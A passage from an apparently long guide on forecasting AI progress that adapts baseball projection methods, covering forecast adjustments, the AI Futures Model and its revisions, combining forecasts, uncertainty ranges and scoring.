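Suppose a forecaster had followed this rule for Cybench in January 2025, with the survey's median of 62% as the unadjusted forecast. The forecaster first adjusts for o1's score of 45%, which was missing from the survey. Going from 35% to 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, and the same gain from 45% gives 71%. The forecaster then subtracts 5 points (a number made up for this example) because developers may not publish high scores.

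| Forecast | Value | Miss against 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 62% | 20 points |
| After correcting the starting score | 71% | 11 points |
| After allowing for unpublished scores | 66% | 16 points |

The separate entries show that the first adjustment helped and the second hurt. A forecaster who kept only the unadjusted and final forecasts would conclude that both adjustments had worked, because the final forecast is more accurate than the unadjusted one. Correcting the starting score would have removed almost half of the error, as it would have for revenue. This kind of adjustment is the easiest to justify because it doesn't require an opinion about the future.

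After enough forecasts, the log can also show how much of each adjustment to keep. Let *a* be an adjustment and *m* the adjustment that would have made the forecast exactly right. The fraction that would have minimized the total squared error is:

fraction to keep = sum of (a × m) / sum of a²

For FrontierMath, the median rose by about 40 points after the o3 announcement, when a rise of about 30 would have been right, so the best fraction of the adjustment to keep was 30 / 40, or three quarters. Keeping only a fraction is shrinkage again, applied to the forecaster's own opinions. One case can't set the fraction, especially since different people answered before and after the announcement. A forecaster would need dozens of recorded adjustments to estimate it. If it came out near zero, the unadjusted trend would have been the better forecast.

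## Decide what a detailed model adds

Detailed models work from causes, so they can forecast a change in the trend before it shows up in the data. One of the most elaborate is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built to predict when AI will take over AI research. The group has graded and revised its forecasts several times, so there is a record to examine, although the main target dates are still ahead.

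### From computing power to a date

The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the December 2025 version. In outline, the calculation is a loop:

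1. Project the computing power and staff that the leading company will have each year.
2. Multiply its training compute by its *software efficiency*, the amount of capability its methods get from each unit of compute. The product is *effective compute*. If training compute doubles and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.
3. Convert effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
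4. Combine human and AI coding labor with the compute set aside for experiments, and adjust for *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The result is the company's research effort.
5. Use that effort to raise software efficiency, allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and return to step 2.

The authors run this loop many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates for each milestone.

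The full model has 33 adjustable inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, makes do with eight. It leaves out research taste, and its central step is:

growth rate of software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is human labor, C is computing power, S is software efficiency and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labor and computing power help, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the other 10% and finish the whole job ten times as fast.

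Research speeds up much less than labor does, because experiments still need computing power. The table sets α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, and holds everything else fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Speedup of labor | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 1.32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.58 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.51 times |

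Kwa also has to estimate how quickly automation increases as AI improves. His range implies that effective compute must grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. That would take 7 to 20 months at the growth rates he assumes for early 2026, which combine to about 13-fold a year.

### Which inputs are measured

The AI Futures Model states that only some of its inputs come from data, while others are intuitive guesses and several are a mixture of the two.

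| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Estimates of past growth, plus a guess about when it will slow |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | METR's tests, which each author interprets separately |
| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgment |
| Whether later doublings take less time | Judgment |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills |
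| How much AI speeds up coders today | Studies and staff surveys that disagree widely |

Inputs set by judgment can matter more than measured ones. Kwa found that changing one input, for whether later doublings take less time, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The argument over AI 2027's curve

The group first became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. An earlier, cruder model supported the scenario.

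titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through that model's code and argued that the choice of curve drove the result. In the faster-than-exponential version, the time horizon at an 80% success rate started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most common date for superhuman coding was still 2026.

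titotal also found that the curve fit the past badly. Run backward, the model implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3% to 30%. The data couldn't settle the curve's shape either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

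Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that a graph they had publicized did not represent the model, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. But he called the model the "least bad" one available and defended including factors that nobody can yet measure. He argued that doublings probably get easier at very long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Even without that assumption, he put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

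Lifland has a point, because leaving a factor out of a model amounts to guessing that it has no effect, but simulating a guess doesn't make it evidence. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* reached a similar conclusion, praising the work as forthright and thorough but warning against taking its conclusions too seriously.

dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asked whether the mathematics was contributing anything. A simulation helps when the rules are well understood and their combined effects are too complicated to work out in one's head, as with the climate. The AI 2027 model mostly projected one number along one curve. dynomight drew 50 plausible curves on METR's graph by hand instead, and counted how many had reached a given horizon by each year. Half of them reached one-month tasks, at an 80% success rate, by early 2032. Half reached one-year tasks by late 2034.

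Hand-drawn curves also contain assumptions, but anyone can see them. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos was about 3 hours in spring 2026. If it keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2028. Only about a tenth of dynomight's curves reached that level by September 2028.

The newer AI Futures Model partly addresses dynomight's objection because it has separate variables for compute, labor and automation, but the rules connecting them are still poorly understood.

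### A year of grades and revisions

The new model moved the authors' median for full coding automation three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the projected date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect, partly by fixing a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the addition of experiment compute, and revised estimates of other inputs added about a year each.

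The authors acknowledge that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence had. If rebuilding a model can move its date by five years, the range of dates from any one version is too narrow. Lifland allowed for this by setting his own median about a year and a half later than the new model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) then compared the scenario with what had happened. It calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the forecast and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%.

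The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65% figure weights each category equally. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph the group had published.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The new grade leaves out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades don't cover the same set.

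Meanwhile, their forecasts had moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's new results. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
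| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August version reduced the model's dependence on the time horizon, since nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. It gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version simple enough to work by hand. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. An uplift of 1 means no help, so he extrapolated uplift minus 1, which he thought was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

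Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The first two changes use real evidence. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. The disagreement over how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the forecast by about 20 months.

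Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon all led to nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed inputs for all three methods himself, and the authors concede they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. It estimated a 1.9-fold speedup and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

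In Kwa's simpler formula, with α at 0.2, speeding up progress 1.7-fold through labor alone would take 14 times as much labor, which means automating about 93% of research tasks. Kwa had put the automated share at 25% to 50% in January.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They tried several simple methods alongside the full model:

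| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
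| AI Futures Model, matched to the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The last date comes from the same model, using only the simulations that matched METR's finding. Those simulations are at the extreme end of the model's range of outcomes. In them, AI's research taste usually equaled a typical human researcher's by September 2026, and further automation then accelerated progress. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later, because improvement was less steep in the remaining simulations.

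They examined both the model's inputs and its structure for the cause of the miss, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This makes the February date less reliable, because if a flawed structure made the model underestimate the probability of a 1.7-fold speedup, the simulations that happened to match that speedup may still be wrong about what comes next.

The 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the 80% as well. METR found that growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks growth in the compute used for experiments is a likely cause. If so, automation caused less of the acceleration, and a forecast that compounds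 its effects is too fast.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from AI research to other tasks. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but METR's evidence covers only AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on collecting data from the outside world. People who doubted that automated AI research would quickly lead to such AI have no reason to change their minds.

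### The case for a detailed model

A trend line with a constant doubling time can't represent AI speeding up its own development. The speedup affects the forecast only after it appears in the data. A detailed model can include it earlier, and the effect can be large. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. When Davidson added feedback from automation in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

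With a detailed model, forecasters can also estimate the effects of hypothetical policies, such as whether limiting chips would slow AI more than limiting research staff. In Kwa's formula, with α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, halving computing power immediately slows software progress by 38%, while halving the staff slows it by 13%. The exponents are educated guesses, but a trend line couldn't provide even a rough comparison. *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to investment and economic growth, has an interactive version in which users can try different policies. In August, the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of training runs, partly to study policies that restrict compute.

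Finally, a detailed model can show which assumption deserves more work. The jump from 2028 to 2049 showed that the AI Futures Model depended heavily on the behavior of very long time horizons, which may never be measurable. That was a good reason to look for another measure, and researchers can at least test coding uplift with experiments.

### Forecasting tasks that AI can't do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) gives a different reason to look beyond trends, which is that there is no useful trend for tasks AI can't do at even a minimal level. For those tasks, he would ask how hard the task is, how much data exists for it and what resources the human brain needs to do it. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level.

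His evidence is that people have been bad at predicting AI's future from its present abilities. A 2016 table of important AI capabilities by the researcher Andrew Ng left out programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Economists of that period described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began generating text and images. Erdil thinks a 2024 economic forecast repeated the mistake. It used estimates of what existing language models could do to predict that AI would add only 0.7% to output over ten years.

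Erdil's alternative also depends on judgment. He reasons that evolution found the brain's learning methods using at most 10^45 operations, and that people have so far used perhaps 10^30 on AI. If each power of ten between those limits is equally likely to contain the amount needed to find equally good methods, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15, giving a 20% chance of finding them by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning. With an upper limit of 10^36, the same method would give 50% before halving.

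The record of such reasoning is mixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it as surprisingly good, citing Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and predicted 2010.

Erdil's distinction helps forecasters decide how much detail a forecast needs. Extrapolation is a good way to forecast next year's time horizon on software tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would also need good judgment, and models were still weak at that in METR's November tests, so extrapolating the software trend isn't enough to forecast when one will arrive.

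### New data or more detail

In baseball, detailed systems beat Marcel by the most on rookies, for whom they had minor-league records that Marcel didn't use. The November revision looks similar because its main evidence came from METR's access to a company's internal models and staff.

Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved 22 months earlier, from about the end of 2028 to February 2027 in the matched model. The simple extrapolation of research taste, using the new evidence, reached July 2027. By this rough comparison, the simple method accounts for 17 of the 22 months and the rest of the model for the other five. This somewhat overstates the simple method's contribution, because it is a stripped-down version of the AI Futures Model and takes the idea of research taste from it.

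Some of the new information was also already available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people had not believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said earlier about their own pace, and were now correcting for that. Cotra notes that in the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

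The size of a revision is a poor measure of its value. Baseball reviewers can tell that minor-league records help because forecasts that use them have smaller errors at the end of the season. Nobody can yet calculate the error of a forecast about superhuman AI researchers. Testing the models on the past is also hard. Kwa thinks it is probably infeasible for his model, which mainly describes AI automating AI research, because very little of that happened before 2025.

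The under-4% forecast comes closest to a real test. At the start of 2026, an author at the AI Futures Project wrote that he was eager to compare the model's predictions with real data on how much AI speeds up research. If METR's estimate is right, the model's forecast with the August inputs was poor. A forecaster who had given the same speedup a 20% chance would deserve at least five times as much credit for that result. But a trend line with a constant doubling time gave it no chance, so the miss isn't a reason to return to simple extrapolation.

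The miss also doesn't show that 2027 is the right date. The forecasts moved later in December 2025 and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three revisions in the same direction might mean the forecasters keep reacting too slowly, in which case even 2027 could be too late. But if each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

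## Combine the forecasts, state the uncertainty and score the result

By this stage a forecaster may have three forecasts of the same quantity: a shrunken trend, an expert's adjusted figure and the output of a detailed model. The simplest way to use all three is to average them. In baseball, the average of several projection systems usually ranks at or near the top for accuracy.

### Averages and fitted weights in baseball

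In the comments on The Hardball Times' review of the 2014 projections, Meyer calculated how the average of the five systems had done. The average had a mean absolute error of .0270 in wOBA, against .0274 for ZiPS, the best single system. Meyer's method put the average at a disadvantage because it averaged projections only for players whom all five systems had projected. Everyone else got the same figure, 20 points below the league average, even if four systems had projected him. ZiPS had the higher R², .330 to .318, but Tango rejects that measure because it ignores errors in how widely a system spreads its projections.

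For the 2025 season, FanGraphs found that the average of four systems was clearly the most accurate for hitters and pitchers, and also the most accurate for rookies. FantasyPros' *Most Accurate Fantasy Baseball Projections* ranked 13 sources for the same season on the statistics that count in fantasy leagues, including playing time. Zeile, a simple average of most of the other sources, came first. ATC, which weights its sources by their past accuracy on each statistic, came second. The two were almost tied on hitters, so this result is not evidence against weighting.

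An average doesn't always win. THE BAT, the best single system in that ranking, had beaten both averages the year before. But averages are consistent across statistics. Zeile, one of the two averages, ranked fourth or better on all 12 statistics, while a version of ZiPS ranked first on stolen bases and 13th on runs batted in.

In *AggPro*, Highley, Snapp and Gore (2009) tried to improve on equal weights. They searched every combination of weights for five systems, kept the one that would have given the lowest root mean square error the previous season, and applied it to the coming season.

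| System | Weight fitted to 2007 | Weight fitted to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill James Handbook | .56 | .37 |
| Marcel | .15 | .35 |
| PECOTA | .29 | .28 |
| CHONE | .00 | .00 |
| ZiPS | .00 | .00 |

AggPro was more accurate, on average across all the statistics, than any of the five systems in both 2008 and 2009. It was also more accurate than using whichever system turned out to be best for each statistic. An average can do this because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one system projects 20 home runs, another projects 30 and the hitter finishes with 25, the average is right even though each system missed by five.

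Highley and colleagues compared AggPro with single systems but not with a plain average, so their result doesn't show that the fitted weights helped. The weights were also unstable. Marcel's more than doubled in a year, even though the search had a whole league of players to work with. ZiPS got no weight at all, yet it was the best single system for hitters in 2014 and 2025. (A weight of zero can mean that a system mostly repeats what the others already contain.)

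Simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat, conclude Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because fitted weights should beat equal weights when there is enough data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives one reason: weights estimated from noisy data can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Structural breaks add to the problem. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that noise in the underlying forecasts can easily hide the effect of changing the weights.

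### How much averaging can help

Suppose k forecasts have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The error of the average is the average of the k errors. Its variance is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding forecasts shrinks only the second part. The first part, ρσ², comes from the error they all share, and it stays the same however many forecasts are combined. The table gives the reduction in typical error, which is the square root of the variance.

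| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 68% | 100% |
| .5 | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| .8 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| .95 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Baseball is near the bottom of this table. In 2014 the five systems had an average error of about .0280, and averaging their projections cut it by 3.4%. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about .92 between the systems' errors. Much of this correlation comes from luck in the season being forecast, since a hitter's lucky season makes every system's projection too low.

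AI forecasts also share data, much of it from METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. A trend line, an expert and a detailed model may therefore all rely on the same METR series, in which case any bias in METR's tasks would affect all three forecasts.

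The three trend-based forecasts for February 2026 all missed in the same direction, by 0.7 to 0.9 doublings, so their average would also have missed by about 0.8 doublings.

Adding a forecast based on different data improves an average much more than adding another based on the same data. If three equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of .95, their average has a typical error only 1.7% below that of a single forecast. Replacing one with an equally accurate forecast whose errors have a correlation of .5 with the other two increases that reduction to 12%. For a forecast of what AI will do inside companies, the replacement could use company records of how staff use AI.

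### Set weights with almost no track record

For two unbiased forecasts with typical errors a and b, the weight on the first that minimizes the expected squared error is:

weight = (b² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

Suppose the second forecast's typical error is 20% larger than the first's. If the correlation between their errors is .8, the best combination gives the first forecast 92% of the weight. If the correlation is .9, it gives the first 129% and the second −29%, which means subtracting part of the second forecast. Telling .8 from .9 would take dozens of scored forecasts of the same quantity, and nobody in AI has that many.

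Wang and colleagues report that ignoring the correlations, and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error, has worked better than trying to estimate them. That gives the better forecast 59% in this example. The weights themselves also need shrinking toward equality:

weight = (n × fitted weight + c × equal weight) / (n + c)

Here n is the number of scored forecasts and c controls the shrinkage. With c at 20, the better forecast's weight is 53% after 10 scored forecasts. Setting c to 20 is a judgment call, but almost any sensible value keeps the weights nearly equal for the first few years.

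Equal weights can reduce accuracy when one forecast is worse than the other. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of .8, their average is less accurate than the better forecast alone when the other's typical error is more than about 11% larger. A forecaster can leave out a method with an obvious fault, such as a straight line that passes 100%. Otherwise, only scored results should change the weights, not persuasive arguments for a method.

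Some AI forecasters are beginning to build track records. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st in a public ranking of 413 people who took the 2025 survey. These are good results, but they come from one year and about a dozen related questions, so they justify at most a small change in the weight given to those forecasters.

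AI forecasting systems also rely on averaging. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning systems in a fall 2025 contest combined several forecasts. This would be stronger evidence if we could compare it with the share of losing systems that did the same.

### Widen the range

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so the forecaster also needs a range. Suppose we want to forecast the longest time horizon of any public model in November 2027, measured on METR's November 2026 tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the starting point at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 110 days, or 3.3 doublings a year. The long-run rate is 1.7 doublings a year. Weighting the two rates equally gives 2.5 doublings a year, so the forecast is 27 × 2^2.5, or about 153 hours.

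The range around that figure has to allow for three kinds of error:

- *Measurement noise.* On METR's original tasks, the record models of 2025 typically fell about 0.3 doublings from their trend line. Noise of that size affects both the starting score and the final one, which gives √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 doublings.
- *Growth-rate error.* A standard error of 0.5 doublings a year adds 0.5 over one year. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total is √(0.42² + 0.5²), or 0.66.
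- *A possible break.* Suppose there is a 25% chance that the pace changes by 1.6 doublings a year, the gap between the long-run rate and the current one. The change is equally likely to be up or down.

| Errors included | Typical error in doublings | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 0.42 | 94 to 250 hours |
| Measurement noise and growth-rate error | 0.66 | 72 to 320 hours |
| All three | 1.03 | 44 to 530 hours |

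The 25% is a guess, but leaving out the break amounts to guessing 0%. Over two years, the forecast error from the growth rate doubles to 1.0 while measurement noise stays the same, so the growth rate soon matters more than the starting score.

These figures apply only to a score on the same tasks. A forecast of models' true time horizon must also allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implied a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, and ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans widens such intervals by 14%. Together, these give a starting error of about 1.0 doublings. The 90% range then runs from less than a third of the central forecast to more than three times it, even if the trend doesn't break.

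Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows that an ordinary range can leave little room for a break in the trend. If her range of 15 to 40 hours follows a bell curve on a log scale, she gave a horizon above 100 hours about a 1% chance. Two months later, her central guess was above 100 hours. Even so, METR's November figure doesn't show that her range was too narrow.

When forecasts disagree, the combined forecast should have a wider range than a typical individual forecast. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 0.66 doublings and their central values are one doubling apart. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √(0.66² + 0.5²), or 0.83 doublings. Agreement between forecasts is a poor reason to narrow the range if they share data.

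### Check for overconfidence

People often give ranges that are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini writes that many people he talks to are very confident about the future of AI, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. To test this impression, he created *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), which has about 30 questions. Respondents give the probability of an event for half of them and a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer for the other half. They can get an email each January from 2026 to 2030 showing how their predictions are doing.

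The questions have definite answers so that predictions can be proven wrong. Carlini notes that "AIs can never reason" is too vague to refute, unlike a prediction that no AI will ever beat a human at the board game Go.

Other evidence on overconfidence is mixed. In the 2025 survey, people's ranges were about the right width for benchmarks but too narrow for revenue. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and finds that their 90% ranges had missed only once, on the video game Angry Birds.

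A forecaster who has scored enough past ranges can correct the width of new ones. If someone's 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time, the ranges should be about twice as wide, because under a bell curve a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the center and a 60% range extends 0.84. The correction needs several years of results, because a single surprise in AI progress can cause half a dozen misses at once, and these should not count as six separate errors.

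### Do the limits found in sports carry over?

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with very simple formulas. For American football, the formula used only home advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games. Its error in predicting the final point difference was 13.7 points, about 3% more than the markets' 13.3. Across nearly 20,000 baseball games, the markets and a similar formula had the same error to two decimal places. The paper suggests that there may be severe limits to prediction in general.

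Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain. World politics has no such rules. On mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters' mean squared error was 0.13 lower than they would have got by guessing 50% every time. In the sports study, the equivalent improvement was 0.04.

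The 3% gap also looks small partly because of how the study expressed it. A naive forecast that assumed an average home advantage in every football game had an error of 14.5 points. By the calculation FanGraphs uses for hitters, the markets' margin over this naive forecast was 5.8 points, about a fifth larger than the simple formula's margin of 4.7.

The study's results for films are more relevant to AI, since nobody tries to make all films earn the same. Predicting average earnings for every film gave an error of 1.90 on a logarithmic scale. A formula using only the number of screens and the number of web searches cut the error to 0.69, and a prediction market reached 0.65. Predicting the average did far worse than it had in sports, but the market still improved only slightly on a formula with two informative inputs.

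The amount of luck in sports is therefore a bad guide to the amount in AI. The small gain from going beyond a good simple formula may carry over, but only where forecasters have enough similar cases to find the informative facts. Goel and colleagues fitted their film formula to 96 other films for each prediction, but there aren't 96 earlier fields like AI.

### A scoring protocol

1. *Fix the target.* Write down the measure, its version, the date, who will report the result and what happens if the test changes.
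2. *Save every forecast.* Record the simple forecast beside the final one, with each adjustment, weight and range, before the result is known.
3. *Score on the target date.* Calculate the errors of the simple and final forecasts in the same units, such as doublings or log-odds.
4. *Score the ranges.* Reward narrow ranges, but penalize misses heavily.
5. *Separate the field from the models.* Report the error in field-wide growth apart from the errors in how models compare.

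The first step prevents many later arguments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* changed its OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and came from a model that may not have been the best available. A question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion had no answer because the company dropped the category.

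For the fourth step, a common score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used several such rules to compare their time-horizon estimates with METR's.

Suppose the time horizon in November 2027 is 300 hours. The range of 94 to 250 hours is 1.4 doublings wide and misses by about 0.26 doublings, so it scores 6.7. The range of 44 to 530 hours is 3.6 doublings wide and contains the outcome, so it scores 3.6, which is better because lower scores are better. If the outcome were 150 hours, the narrow range would score better, with 1.4 against 3.6, so one result isn't enough to tell which width was right.

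The fifth step is needed because baseball's usual adjustment for the league average would hide a field-wide miss. Suppose forecasts for four models are too low by 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 doublings. The average miss is 1.0, and subtracting it leaves a root-mean-square error of about 0.16. A baseball review would report only the 0.16, although the field-wide miss accounts for 98% of the squared error.

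The scores can also show which step went wrong.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a measure | The leading models differ by less than the noise, or scores rise while performance on real work doesn't |
| Cleaning the record | Removing one model or one evaluator changes the growth rate by more than its stated error |
| Weighting and shrinking | Forecasts keep missing on the side of the average they shrink toward, or keep overshooting after each unusual result |
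| Choosing a curve | Misses in one direction grow steadily as the forecast looks further ahead |
| Adjusting for judgment | The unadjusted forecasts have the smaller total error |
| Using a detailed model | Rebuilding the model moves its dates more than new data do, or it loses to the trend on scored questions |
| Combining | All the forecasts miss in the same direction by similar amounts |
| Setting the range | Over several years, 90% ranges contain far fewer than 90% of the outcomes, or contain all of them with plenty of room to spare |
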